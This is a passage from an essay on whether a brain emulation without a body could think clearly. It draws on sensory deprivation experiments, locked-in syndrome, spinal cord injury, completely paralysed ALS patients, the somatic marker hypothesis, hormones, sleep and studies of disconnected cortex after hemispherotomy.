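A suggestible mind gives less reliable advice, because its answers depend partly on who spoke to it last. Brainwashing was one of the reasons for the McGill research, so Hebb's group also tested whether isolation made people more suggestible. They played isolated volunteers one-sided evidence for psychic phenomena. Afterwards the volunteers believed more strongly in ghosts, poltergeists and clairvoyance, and the effect lasted at least two weeks.

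Myers and Suedfeld then tested attitudes towards Turks, about whom few of their American volunteers probably had firm opinions. Several days of isolation with pro-Turkish propaganda made the volunteers view Turks more favourably. The change was larger among less intelligent volunteers and those who tended to think in simple, concrete terms. An emulation of a capable expert might therefore resist propaganda better than the average volunteer did. However, Zubek noted that researchers still knew little about what else affects the size of the change.

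Isolated people also want to hear things they would normally avoid. At McGill, Bexton offered volunteers stock market reports, soap opera advertisements and sermons for children. The volunteers asked for more of these in the second half of their stay than in the first. In Myers's later studies of naval recruits, isolated men listened to stock reports for longer on the sixth day than on the first, while men living normally listened less and less. Myers and colleagues also isolated soldiers, who wanted information even when it contradicted their beliefs.

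This appetite for information could be useful in an adviser, since someone who wants to hear contrary evidence is easier to correct. It is most dangerous when all the messages come from one source. An emulation that hears only from its owner would be hungry for news but have nothing to compare the owner's version with.

### What the volunteers saw

Nine of Doane's 13 volunteers had visual hallucinations. Their first hallucinations began between half an hour and 55 hours in, at about 31 hours on average. Of the 29 earlier volunteers, 18 had hallucinations whose timing he could determine, seven were unsure when they had them or whether they had been awake, and four were confident that they had none.

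The images usually began as patches of light or thin lines. Some volunteers went on to see repeated patterns like wallpaper, then objects, and a few saw whole scenes with people and landscapes. According to Time, one student watched a set of gigantic false teeth float down a river on a raft. When Doane asked volunteers to see a particular thing, they rarely could, though they sometimes saw something related. One man who tried to see a bottle of beer saw an empty bottle upside down.

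When the mask came off, all 13 men also saw the real world distorted. Flat floorboards seemed to rise into a ridge or sink into a hollow, and colours looked unusually bright. Most of this passed within twenty minutes.

Later researchers did not find these distortions. Zubek found none after two weeks of similar conditions, and he lists other groups in several countries that also failed to find them. He could not explain the difference, but his best guess was that some peculiar combination of procedure, personality and motivation had produced the effects at McGill.

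The disagreement about hallucinations arose because researchers used different definitions. Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in darkness and silence for three days. Of these, 74% reported seeing lights, spots, patterns or objects, 23% reported images they could not control, and 2% reported uncontrollable images that also seemed real, at least at first. The Manitoba and Princeton laboratories used something like this strictest definition and found few cases.

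These figures greatly weaken the argument that an upload without senses would go mad. A person can see coloured patterns in the dark and still think clearly, and can ignore an image they know is not real. But the 2% is more worrying for an upload than for a volunteer, because a volunteer can take off the mask and check.

### How much was expectation

The psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague Scheibe (1964) suspected that some of the symptoms came from how the experimenters treated volunteers. A volunteer who signs a frightening release form and finds a panic button by his chair can tell that something unpleasant is supposed to happen. To test this, Orne and Scheibe kept these cues and removed the sensory deprivation.

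Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room. They had two comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and an optional adding task, and could hear cars and birdsong. Ten of them first met an experimenter in a white coat, who asked whether they had fainting spells. Nearby was a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray". These students signed a release form and learned how to use a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them that they were a control group.

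The students who had the alarming introduction grew restless after the first hour. Some reported that the walls were wavering or that objects on the desk were moving, and one pressed the button and complained of "disorganization of senses". Orne and Scheibe compared the groups on 14 measures from tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation. The alarmed group did worse, or changed more in the expected direction, on 13 of them. Six of these differences were statistically significant, but at a lenient threshold that allows a one in ten chance of a false positive.

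So expectation alone can produce mild versions of many of the symptoms, but it may not have produced all of them at McGill. Orne and Scheibe say that their data do not show what real deprivation does. Zubek repeats the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman's point that neither the first McGill experimenters nor their volunteers expected hallucinations, and that later studies, in which people did expect them, found fewer. Expectation could more easily have affected Doane's results, because he told volunteers on the way in to report any "visual images", the sort of cue Orne and Scheibe had in mind.

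Myers and colleagues found that isolated soldiers often reported seeing things, but control soldiers reported equally frequent and vivid images after only a short time in the dark. Much of what people reported after days of isolation may therefore be what anybody sees in the dark when asked to pay attention.

Expectation can also make deprivation pleasant. In the early tank experiments, volunteers wore a blacked-out mask and lay submerged in slowly flowing water at 34.5°C. They were told not to move, and none could bear it for more than about eight hours. Today people pay to float on warm, very salty water in a dark, quiet tank, usually for an hour or so, and many find it deeply restful. Researchers have begun to study such floats as a way to relieve anxiety. The customers know when the session will end and expect to enjoy it, so we can't infer much from their experience about the fourth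 day in a cubicle. But it shows that a lack of input is not distressing in itself. An emulation that expected a quiet interval of known length might find it restful too.

### Darkness and a blank field have different effects

The experiments restricted the senses in two ways. Some researchers reduced the input as far as they could, with darkness, silence and padded gloves. Others, including the McGill group, kept the input strong but removed all pattern from it, so volunteers saw an even glow and heard a steady hum.

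Patternless input usually does more harm than darkness, although darkness seems more extreme. It impaired more kinds of thinking in Zubek's tests. It also slowed the alpha rhythm, the main rhythm of the resting brain, by 1.21 cycles per second over a week, compared with 0.85 in darkness and silence.

Doane found that the same volunteers hallucinated more in diffuse light than in complete darkness. When he moved five men who were hallucinating in diffuse light into darkness, their images became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded. Within two hours, three of the men saw nothing and the other two saw much less. He kept two more men in darkness from the start and gave them the translucent mask only near the end. Both reported hallucinations almost as soon as the light came in. This suggests that the men weren't merely seeing what they thought a deprived person should see, because more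 deprivation ought then to have produced more images.

Samson (1966) offers two possible reasons for the difference. Cells in the sense organs fire spontaneously, and they may do so more in darkness than under a constant glow, so a brain in the dark may receive a more active signal. People are also used to darkness, which they experience every night, and almost never see a featureless field of light.

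Losing only one sense has different effects. Four of Doane's volunteers wore the mask but could talk, listen to the radio and walk about. Two of them hallucinated, one for the first time while out on a walk. At Manitoba, people who spent a week in darkness with their other senses unrestricted became more sensitive to touch, pain, smell and sound, and some of the improvement lasted for days after they returned to the light. Blind people think as well as anyone else, so there is no reason to expect an emulation that could hear but not see to lose its ability to think clearly.

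### Why a deprived brain produces images

People who lose much of their sight to eye disease sometimes begin to see patterns, faces or figures that are not there. They are otherwise clear-headed and usually know the images are not real. Doctors call this Charles Bonnet syndrome, after the eighteenth-century Swiss naturalist who described it in his grandfather. Because the visual parts of the brain still work, the syndrome is a good test for theories of why missing input produces images.

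Doane collected similar reports about patients with cataracts, who saw moving figures and wallpaper designs in full colour. Many were elderly and became delirious a few nights after a surgeon bandaged their eyes, and the risk rose with age. The link with age could matter for emulations, since present methods can only scan the dead and many donors would be old.

Doane explained the images by proposing that neurons cut off from their usual input become more sensitive. Physiologists had found that when they broke a chain of neurons, the ones beyond the break responded more strongly to whatever still reached them. In a person who has gone blind, stray activity in the visual system that would normally have no noticeable effect might then be enough to set off an image. A gradual rise in sensitivity would explain why most of the McGill volunteers saw nothing for many hours. It also fits the order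 in which the images appeared, because sensitivity increases most and fastest near the break. The first visual areas, which deal with simple features such as edges, would therefore be affected before the areas that deal with faces and scenes. The explanation fits less well with the man who saw lights after half an hour, though Doane suggested that some people have a lower threshold.

Another possibility is that perception breaks down because the whole brain becomes less alert when too little is happening. Doane thought this might contribute, but his results count against it as the main cause. Three of his four volunteers with masks had visual disturbances even though they had plenty to keep them alert. Hallucinations also became stronger when volunteers were active or uncomfortable.

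A more recent account holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and uses the actual signals to correct its mistakes. When the signals stop, nothing corrects the predictions, and the person experiences some of them as sights. These images would then come from what the brain has learned. Reports on phantom limbs, which people still feel after an amputation, offer weak support for this. One study of 24 children found no phantoms in those who lost the limb before the age of six, although Doane considered it far from conclusive.

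Several of these processes could occur together, but they have different implications for an emulation. Neurons can become more sensitive only in a model that includes slow changes in how they respond, and current brain models mostly lack these changes. An emulation without them might not have hallucinations caused by increased sensitivity, but it would be a less faithful copy. If the images are instead uncorrected predictions, any emulation that perceives as a brain does would be prone to them.

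### What carries over to an emulation

All the volunteers still had some sensory input. They felt the bed beneath them, heard their own breathing and heartbeat, and ate regular meals. Even in the dark, a person's optic nerve is active. An emulation whose sensory neurons are all silent is therefore more like someone whose nerves have been cut than someone in a dark room. When an amputation stops a nerve's signals, the person usually feels a phantom of the missing part. One compilation that Doane cites found phantoms after nearly 93% of 1,576 amputations. No living person has lost every sense in this way at once, so we cannot learn from the deprivation experiments how bad complete silence would be.

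But the operators of an emulation don't have to leave its sensory inputs silent. They could feed the optic nerve the irregular background activity of an eye in the dark, and do the same for the other senses. This should work much better than a recording of a room, because in darkness there is no picture that should change when the emulation moves its eyes. The emulation would then be in something like Zubek's dark and silent condition, which impaired thinking less than a constant glow did. A constant value on every input could be among the worst choices, though a programmer might well pick it as the neutral option.

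An emulation with a text channel or a voice would also have meaningful patterns to attend to. The closest comparison would then be Doane's masked volunteers, who had conversation and the radio. Three of the four had visual disturbances, but Doane did not test their reasoning. Evidence of how well people think in that condition therefore has to come from the lives of blind people, who receive far more sensory input than a voice.

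The volunteers could also leave, and more than a third of the soldiers in the cubicles asked to come out before the four days were up. Those soldiers had found the isolation more stressful than the others did. Most of what researchers know about long isolation therefore comes from people who could tolerate it. An emulation that cannot leave might have the temperament of someone who would have left on the first day.

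An emulation could also run faster than a human brain, which would make isolation last longer for it. Zubek's longest experiments lasted 14 days, and afterwards some volunteers could not bring themselves to study or do much else for as long as eight days. An emulation running at a hundred times natural speed would reach the McGill group's average time for a first hallucination in about 20 minutes. If its operators went home for eight hours, it would experience 33 days alone. They could prevent this by pausing it before they left, so that it experienced no time between one conversation and the next.

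## The effects of losing movement and signals from the body

People who cannot move or feel their bodies are an obvious test of whether a mind needs one. Commenters discussed them in 2023 on the internet forum LessWrong, under *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme to upload human brains. One commenter wrote that keeping an upload sane, or communicating with it, would require giving it the illusion of a body and a stimulating environment. Another called this an overstatement, because people whose injuries have taken away movement and feeling in almost all of their body are unhappy about it but remain sane and able to communicate. The first commenter conceded the point and said that emulating the head might be enough, but added that few people are completely locked in with no rich sensation, and that nobody is quite sure what is going on in those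 who are.

The second commenter was right about sanity, at least for people who keep some way to communicate, and may have been too pessimistic about happiness. The first commenter's reservation has proved much harder to settle.

### Thinking in locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome usually results from a stroke in the pons, part of the brainstem, that cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles. The patient still sees, hears and feels but cannot speak or move their limbs. In the classical form, the patient can only blink and move their eyes up and down (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009, *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome*). Patients with the incomplete form can make some other movements, and those with the total form cannot even move their eyes.

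Most patients communicate by code. A helper recites the alphabet, starting with the most common letters, and the patient blinks at the right one. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a former editor of the French magazine *Elle*, dictated a book this way with his left eyelid, composing each passage in his head beforehand. His book is good evidence that a person can still do open-ended work without moving, even though this was the kind of work that suffered most in the sensory deprivation experiments.

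Researchers have also given locked-in patients standard tests that they can answer with their eyes. *Neuropsychological testing in the locked-in syndrome* describes an early attempt with five patients and ten healthy controls. When researchers tested ten patients one to six years after their brain injury, all had normal verbal intelligence. Five did poorly on at least one test, but three had further damage in the cortex or thalamus, and the other two showed only weakness or fatigue on one or two tasks.

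In another group's less reassuring study, nine patients did worse than 16 healthy people at mental arithmetic, problem solving, understanding complex sentences, and remembering visual and spatial information after a delay. Four of the nine had trouble with at least three of the 19 subtests, and the researchers could not trace this to damage in any particular place.

A much larger study suggests that damage to other parts of the brain greatly affects how well locked-in patients think. *The clinical and cognitive spectrum of locked-in syndrome* (Kumral, Dorukoglu and colleagues, 2022) followed 100 patients for a year after a stroke that had damaged only the pons in 72 of them and other areas as well in 28. At the start, 43% of the patients with damage only in the pons were properly oriented in time and place, compared with 18% of the rest. A year later, the two groups still differed in how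 well they followed complex commands and how intelligibly they spoke. *Cognitive impairments in the locked-in syndrome* (2005) describes one patient who had difficulty with higher-level thinking but improved for at least two years after the stroke. If paralysis itself gradually impaired thinking, one would expect the patient to have got worse.

A good emulation of a healthy brain would have no stroke damage, so the test results probably overstate what it would lose from paralysis alone. However, if its operators decoded its output wrongly, they might take a thinking mind for a failed copy. Locked-in patients face a similar problem. In a survey of 44 French patients, diagnosis took an average of 78 days, and several patients waited more than four years. A relative was the first to realise that the patient was conscious in 55% of cases, and a doctor in only 23%.

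### How locked-in patients rate their lives

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and asked them to rate their present wellbeing. The scale ran from −5, as bad as the worst period of their life, to +5, as good as the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 patients who gave usable answers, 47 rated themselves at zero or above, with a median of +3, although healthy people tend to assume that life in this condition must be miserable. The other 18 had a median of −4.

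Bruno and colleagues call the first 47 patients happy, but only half of those patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Among all the patients, only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. However, just four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

The sample probably leaned towards happier patients. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and those who skipped the wellbeing questions tended to be in more pain. Patients also needed a carer's help to answer, which may have discouraged complaints. Of the 65, 55% had recovered some speech, which was associated with being happy. Many were therefore no longer locked in as completely as Bauby was.

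Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier on average. They may have adapted, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner. Surveying the same people over time gives better evidence, as Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues did in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, they surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life. How disabled a patient was in 2007 did not predict their quality of life six years later.

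The first hours may be much worse than the later years. Surgical patients sometimes wake during an operation because the anaesthetist has given them enough muscle relaxant to paralyse them but too little anaesthetic. These patients say the worst part was desperately wanting to move or speak and being unable to, and some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. An emulation that started with no working output would be in a similar position. Its operators could reduce the shock by warning the donor before the scan and by speaking to the emulation as soon as it woke.

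### Spinal cord injury

Locked-in patients cannot move but can usually still feel. A complete spinal cord injury high in the neck also takes away most feeling below the neck, so it is closer to the injuries the second commenter had in mind. The brain still gets signals from the face, and from many internal organs through the vagus nerve, which does not run through the spinal cord.

*‘Time is of the essence’*, the protocol for a trial of exercise after spinal cord injury, cites earlier research in which up to 64% of injured people had cognitive impairments, with a risk 13 times that of uninjured people. If losing the body's signals caused these impairments, an emulation without a body would be at risk of them too.

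But there are other likely causes, including brain injury, since an accident that breaks somebody's neck often injures their brain too. *SCREENING AND OUTCOMES OF CO-OCCURRING TRAUMATIC BRAIN INJURY* reports that 41% of a sample of 256 people in rehabilitation for spinal cord injury also had a brain injury. It also summarises a 1997 study that compared 91 people, injured 17 years earlier on average, with 75 healthy volunteers. The researchers sorted the injured people into six groups by their pattern of test scores. Two groups had normal scores, and most people in them had no brain injury. Two others had problems with attention, speed or flexible thinking that the researchers linked to brain injuries. Of the remaining two groups, one was only slow and the other had poor memory, so brain injury may not explain everything.

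Poor circulation might explain some of the rest. Spinal cord injury disrupts the nerves that regulate the heart and blood vessels, and it may also damage the brain's arteries and reduce its blood supply. An emulation would not have this problem unless its programmers modelled poor circulation.

The comparisons are also poor evidence of decline. *Improving Assessment of Cognitive Impairment after Spinal Cord Injury* objects that most, if not all, of the studies claiming a higher risk compared injured people with uninjured people. A low score shows decline only if the same person used to score higher, and hardly anyone has taken a cognitive test shortly before their injury. The missing signals could still have a small effect. But even the worst figures concern mild impairment, and a person with mild impairment can reason and hold a conversation.

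### When no movement is left

The first commenter was more interested in people who have no way to communicate at all. Most of what researchers know about them comes from patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Patients on a ventilator can live long enough to lose even their eye movements, and doctors then call them completely locked in. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that nobody can then even detect that these patients are conscious.

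For years, researchers tried and failed to communicate with completely locked-in patients through brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity into commands. The psychologist Niels Birbaumer and others wondered whether the patients had stopped forming intentions. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, explain the reasoning behind this conjecture, which they call the extinction of goal-directed thinking. People learn to act on purpose by repeatedly responding to a prompt, noticing the effect, and comparing it with the effect they wanted. An animal that has learned to press a lever for food stops pressing it when the food stops coming. Similarly, a completely paralysed person whose intentions never have any effect may eventually stop forming them.

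This conjecture concerns $h$, how the world responds to what the brain does. An emulation might receive films, music and news all day and still lose its goals because nothing it did had any effect.

The strongest form of the conjecture is doubtful because some mental acts have effects inside the head. Someone who adds numbers silently gets an answer and can check it, and prisoners have played chess in their heads. So an emulation without any output could still pursue and reach some goals, though only ones that needed nothing from the world.

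In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others reported in *PLOS Biology* that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions through a cap that used light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood. Another researcher reanalysed the data and could not reproduce the result. In 2019, the German Research Foundation concluded that Chaudhary and Birbaumer had committed scientific misconduct, and the journal retracted the paper. Both men stood by their findings.

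By then, the researchers were already working with a patient who had a brain implant, a German man with ALS born in 1985. He had previously spelled sentences by moving his eyes slightly while electrodes picked up the small voltage changes as his eyes turned. Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) report in *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* that four patients close to complete paralysis could spell sentences this way. By February 2019, the man's eye signals had become too weak. The next month, surgeons placed two grids of 64 electrodes each in areas of his brain that control movement.

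In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022), Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues report that for almost three months they asked the patient to try or imagine movements, but could not decode any reliable answer. On day 86, they began playing a tone that rose and fell with the firing rate of a few of his neurons, and asked him to match a target tone. He could move the pitch on the first attempt and matched the target on day 98. From day 106, he chose letters by pushing the tone up for "yes" and down for "no" while a synthetic voice read out the options.

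He spelled slowly and inconsistently. The team held sessions on 135 days. On 28 of these, he did not control the tone well enough to start spelling, and on 63 he spelled nothing intelligible. On the other 44, he produced about one character a minute, while ALS patients who can still use an eye-tracker average more than 23. But he clearly had goals. He asked for goulash soup, a head massage and an album by the band Tool, and invited his four-year-old son to watch a film with him. He also suggested that the team improve the software by turning on word recognition and letting him save and edit whole phrases.

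Three of the paper's authors judged which messages were intelligible, and no independent team has repeated the experiment with another patient. These limitations matter given the retraction. Still, the new evidence is stronger than the old, because a patient answering yes-or-no questions at random would be right half the time, but one choosing letters at random would be very unlikely to spell out a request for goulash soup.

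Before the implant, supporters of the conjecture had said that a single completely locked-in patient could refute it by learning to use such a device after losing all movement, with no earlier practice on it. This man nearly met that condition, since controlling the tone was new to him, although he already knew how the speller arranged the letters. Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, conclude that the conjecture needs reformulating to account for how long a patient has been immobile and how other people treat them. The man had been without reliable communication for only about four months when he first controlled the tone, so his case provides little evidence about somebody who has had no effect on the world for ten years.

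It is hard to tell why some patients never learn to use a device, because ALS can affect thinking directly. According to *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces*, about half of ALS patients have cognitive deficits, mostly mild, and 5 to 15% have frontotemporal dementia. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a patient with no reliable movement who learned new associations slowly but then grouped the items as healthy people do.

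Even a very narrow channel would give an emulation's actions some effect, and that might be enough for a long time. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that one person with late-stage ALS used an implant independently at home for about seven years. Delay could matter more than bandwidth, because people and animals learn less easily when the result of an action comes late. The German patient heard the tone change every quarter of a second, but a fast-running emulation that waited days of subjective time for each reply would have far less to learn from.

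### What paralysed people still have

All these patients kept much more than an isolated emulation might. The man with the implant could hardly see by the end, but he could hear, and his wife and son were in the house. In the French survey, 64% of the patients had a partner.

Most of the locked-in patients could also still feel their bodies. The first sentence that one locked-in man, Philippe Vigand, spelled out on a letter board was "my feet hurt". In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those in pain had not told the clinical staff.

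Someone paralysed by a broken neck still has a heart that beats, a stomach that empties and blood that carries hormones to the brain. The exchange on LessWrong overlooked these signals from inside the body. Paralysed people who think clearly have shown that the mind can do without movement, and perhaps without much of the sense of touch, but because they still receive internal signals, they cannot show that it can do without those too.

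### Whether decisions need bodily reactions

The best-known argument that reasoning depends on such signals is Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. He developed it to explain patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They could score normally on intelligence tests and describe the likely consequences of a choice, but they made ruinous decisions about money, work and family. Damasio proposed that they lacked a bodily warning that healthy people rely on, which works as follows:

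1. A bad outcome, such as losing a lot of money, causes a bodily reaction. The heart speeds up, the stomach tightens and the palms sweat.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that reaction and the kind of choice that led to it.
3. When the person considers a similar choice, this area sets off a weaker version of the reaction.
4. The brain senses the reaction, which puts the person off the choice, sometimes before they can say why.

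If this is right, an emulation with a constant heartbeat and no stomach might know all the facts and choose badly.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study such decisions in the laboratory. A player receives $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how long the game will last. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry penalties, which total $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B, so the player loses $250 overall. For every ten cards from C or D, the penalties total $250, so the player gains $250. Healthy players usually start with A and B and move to C and D, but patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep choosing A and B.

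In 1997, the same group measured how much players sweated before each choice and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. After a few losses, the ten healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck. This happened before they could say that those decks were risky, and at about the same time as they started to avoid them. The six patients did not develop the reaction. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them. Bechara and Damasio concluded that the body had guided the healthy players before they knew what to do.

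Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. They suspected that the original questions were too vague to bring out what players knew, so they asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and many knew this before they consistently acted on it. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their choices, and might also have caused the sweating. Maia and McClelland also offered a different explanation for the patients' poor choices. The bad decks look better at first because the big penalties come later, so a player has to abandon an early preference, which people with ventromedial damage are known to find difficult in other tasks too.

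Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis required only that emotional signals help people decide, not that the signals be unconscious. They could also cite the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. The reply is fair, but it removes what made the 1997 result striking. If the players already knew which decks were bad, their sweating no longer shows that the body helped them find out.

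A more direct test is to give the gambling task to people whose bodily reactions are missing or cannot reach the brain normally. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, so a threatening choice causes little or no bodily reaction. Patients with this disease did as well on the task as healthy people. In 2001, Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll found the same in people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck, whose brains receive much less information from the body.

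Both groups still received some signals from the body through the vagus nerve and the blood. The patients had also lived for decades with normal bodily reactions before they fell ill, but this does not weaken the comparison with an emulation of an adult, which would have the same history.

Damasio also allowed for a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which brain areas that normally register the state of the body reproduce the pattern of a reaction without the body taking part. This makes his hypothesis harder to refute, since a patient who decides well without bodily reactions may be using the loop. An emulation could use it too, because the loop is in the brain and a good scan would copy it. Whether such patients use the loop or decide well without it, an emulation of somebody with ordinary judgment should not need a body to tell a good bet from a bad one.

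### What reaches the brain through the blood

A person with a severed spinal cord and failing autonomic nerves would still have normal hormones. Many hormones pass from the blood into the brain and act directly on neurons, and some brain areas detect substances in the blood where the barrier between blood and brain is thin. No one can survive losing this chemical connection, but doctors often see people with too much or too little of one substance.

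| Signal | Effect of a wrong level in living people | What an emulation would need in order to think clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Too little causes confusion, then unconsciousness | A normal value wherever the model uses one |
| Thyroid hormone | Too little slows thinking over weeks and can resemble dementia | A constant normal value |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone | Too much or too little can harm memory and mood | A normal level, probably with a daily rhythm |
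| Immune signals | During an infection, they cause tiredness, low mood and withdrawal from company | A constant low value |
| Carbon dioxide | A modest rise causes a desperate need to breathe | A constant normal value |

Patients who take replacement hormones are the best evidence of how crude the simulated hormone levels could be. People without a thyroid gland can take one tablet a day, which keeps the hormone nearly constant. People whose adrenal glands have failed take cortisol tablets two or three times a day, which only roughly imitates the natural rhythm. Some of these patients complain of tiredness, but most can work and think normally. So the operators could probably supply hormones on a simple schedule without simulating the glands.

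Glucose matters mainly as fuel, which an emulation might not need. But some neurons also sense glucose to regulate hunger, and a low simulated level might leave the emulation permanently hungry with no way to eat.

An error in the simulated level of carbon dioxide could cause especially severe distress. In 1990, Robert Banzett and colleagues briefly paralysed healthy volunteers completely while a ventilator breathed for them. When the researchers raised the carbon dioxide in the volunteers' blood without changing the ventilator's rhythm, the volunteers felt a strong hunger for air, even though their breathing muscles were not working. An emulation with too much carbon dioxide in its simulated blood might therefore feel that it was suffocating for as long as it ran. Its operators could not safely copy the level from the donor's blood, because a dying person's blood chemistry is often far from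 normal. They could not safely copy the donor's immune signals either, because these are high in many people who are about to die.

Keeping the simulated body chemistry constant might be enough for an emulation to think clearly, but not for it to be a faithful copy of the person. It would never grow hungry before lunch, and its cortisol would not rise before a difficult meeting. It might seem oddly even-tempered, and the donor's relatives might notice this before it showed up in any test.

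### Sleep

The brain produces sleep. While a person is awake, substances such as adenosine build up in the brain and make the person sleepier. A small group of neurons above the point where the optic nerves cross acts as a clock, and light reaching the eyes keeps it in time with the day. An emulation that reproduced these processes would get tired. In the comments on the blog post *Michael Graziano on mind uploading*, a reader asks how an upload of a sleeping person would wake up. The blogger answers that it would wake as anybody does, when its sleep cycle ended or a stimulus roused it.

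Keeping the emulation awake would be a mistake, though its operators might be tempted to do that or to leave the build-up of adenosine out of the model. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues found that people who spent six hours or less in bed each night for two weeks did as badly on some tests as people who had missed up to two whole nights' sleep, yet felt only slightly sleepy. A sleep-deprived emulation might similarly give poor advice while sincerely reporting that it felt fine.

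Leaving out tiredness would also risk harming the emulation's memory and learning. Sleep helps the brain store new memories and, according to one influential theory, weakens synapses that have grown stronger during the day, so that they don't all reach their maximum strength. If that is right, an emulation that never slept might slowly lose the ability to learn. Researchers don't yet know enough about what sleep does to build a substitute, so the safest course would be to copy the whole process and let the emulation sleep.

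An emulation would not need a body to sleep. The brain's clock controls the gland that makes melatonin, a hormone released at night, through the upper spinal cord. People whose cord is completely severed in the neck therefore produce almost no melatonin. They often sleep badly, but they do sleep. An emulation would also need a regular signal for day and night, because the human clock runs slightly slow without light to correct it. If the emulation ran at a hundred times natural speed, its simulated sun would have to rise about every 14 minutes.

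## Brains and brain models run without a body

The brain of someone who is paralysed and numb below the neck still receives signals from inside the body. The brain tissue that receives the fewest signals is in surgical patients and laboratory animals. Computer models of fly and worm brains are closer to emulations, and researchers have run them with and without simulated bodies.

### Disconnected cortex in living patients

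Some children have epilepsy that starts in one damaged half of the brain and does not respond to drugs. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect the diseased cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) from the other hemisphere, the brainstem, and the thalamus and basal ganglia deep inside the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Seizures can then no longer spread, and the child goes on thinking and talking with the other hemisphere. The disconnected cortex exchanges no signals with the rest of the brain or the body, except that in some patients it still receives signals about smell.

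Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared scalp recordings from ten awake children before surgery and between seven months and three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and the rear part of one in the other three. The children lay quietly during the recordings, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. After surgery, the connected hemisphere showed the normal pattern of wakefulness, but the disconnected cortex produced large, slow waves like those of deep sleep, at fewer than two a second.

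The team also measured how steeply the signal's power falls as its frequency rises. If the power at frequency $\nu$ is roughly proportional to $\nu^{\beta}$, then $\beta$ is the spectral exponent, which becomes more negative as slow activity comes to dominate. It distinguishes wakefulness from deep sleep and anaesthesia, and correctly identifies locked-in patients as conscious. After surgery, it fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Its average value there lay between the values recorded from 44 healthy children in the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep.

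The healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections to the other side, but its activity did not slow down. The disconnected cortex had lost its input from the thalamus and brainstem as well, which probably put it into a sleep-like state. This state differed from ordinary sleep in that the waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. Colombo and colleagues think cortex produces slow waves by default when nothing else drives it. Small slabs of cortex isolated in animals are silent for long periods between bursts of activity, while larger slabs produce continuous slow waves.

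### Islands of awareness

In 2020, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether tissue like this could be an "island of awareness", conscious but cut off from everything outside it. All three later worked on the recordings of the ten children.

The idea is worth taking seriously for three reasons. People who have had one hemisphere removed are conscious, so a single hemisphere is enough for consciousness. Unlike brain tissue grown in a dish, the disconnected cortex spent years in contact with a body and a world before it was cut off. Two earlier studies with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, also found that regions of the disconnected hemisphere still became active together in the usual networks. These included the default mode network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves.

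However, the same networks can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, so their presence does not show that anybody is daydreaming. The electrical recordings are better evidence, and they count against awareness. During a slow wave, cortical neurons briefly fall silent, which interrupts the complex exchanges between regions that many researchers think consciousness requires. But people woken from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep report some kind of experience about 30% of the time, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Electrical activity in the children's diseased cortex was also slightly slower than on the healthy side before surgery. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude only that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced.

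Even if the disconnected cortex had looked fully awake, it might not have been reasoning. Somebody doing long division and somebody with a tune stuck in their head both show a waking pattern. Researchers test a person's reasoning by setting a problem and checking the answer, but disconnected cortex cannot receive the problem or reply. Colombo and colleagues suggest two other tests, though neither would test for reasoning. To test for consciousness, researchers could send a magnetic pulse into the tissue and measure how complex its response is. To test for memory, if the tissue still receives smells, they could check whether it responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar ones.

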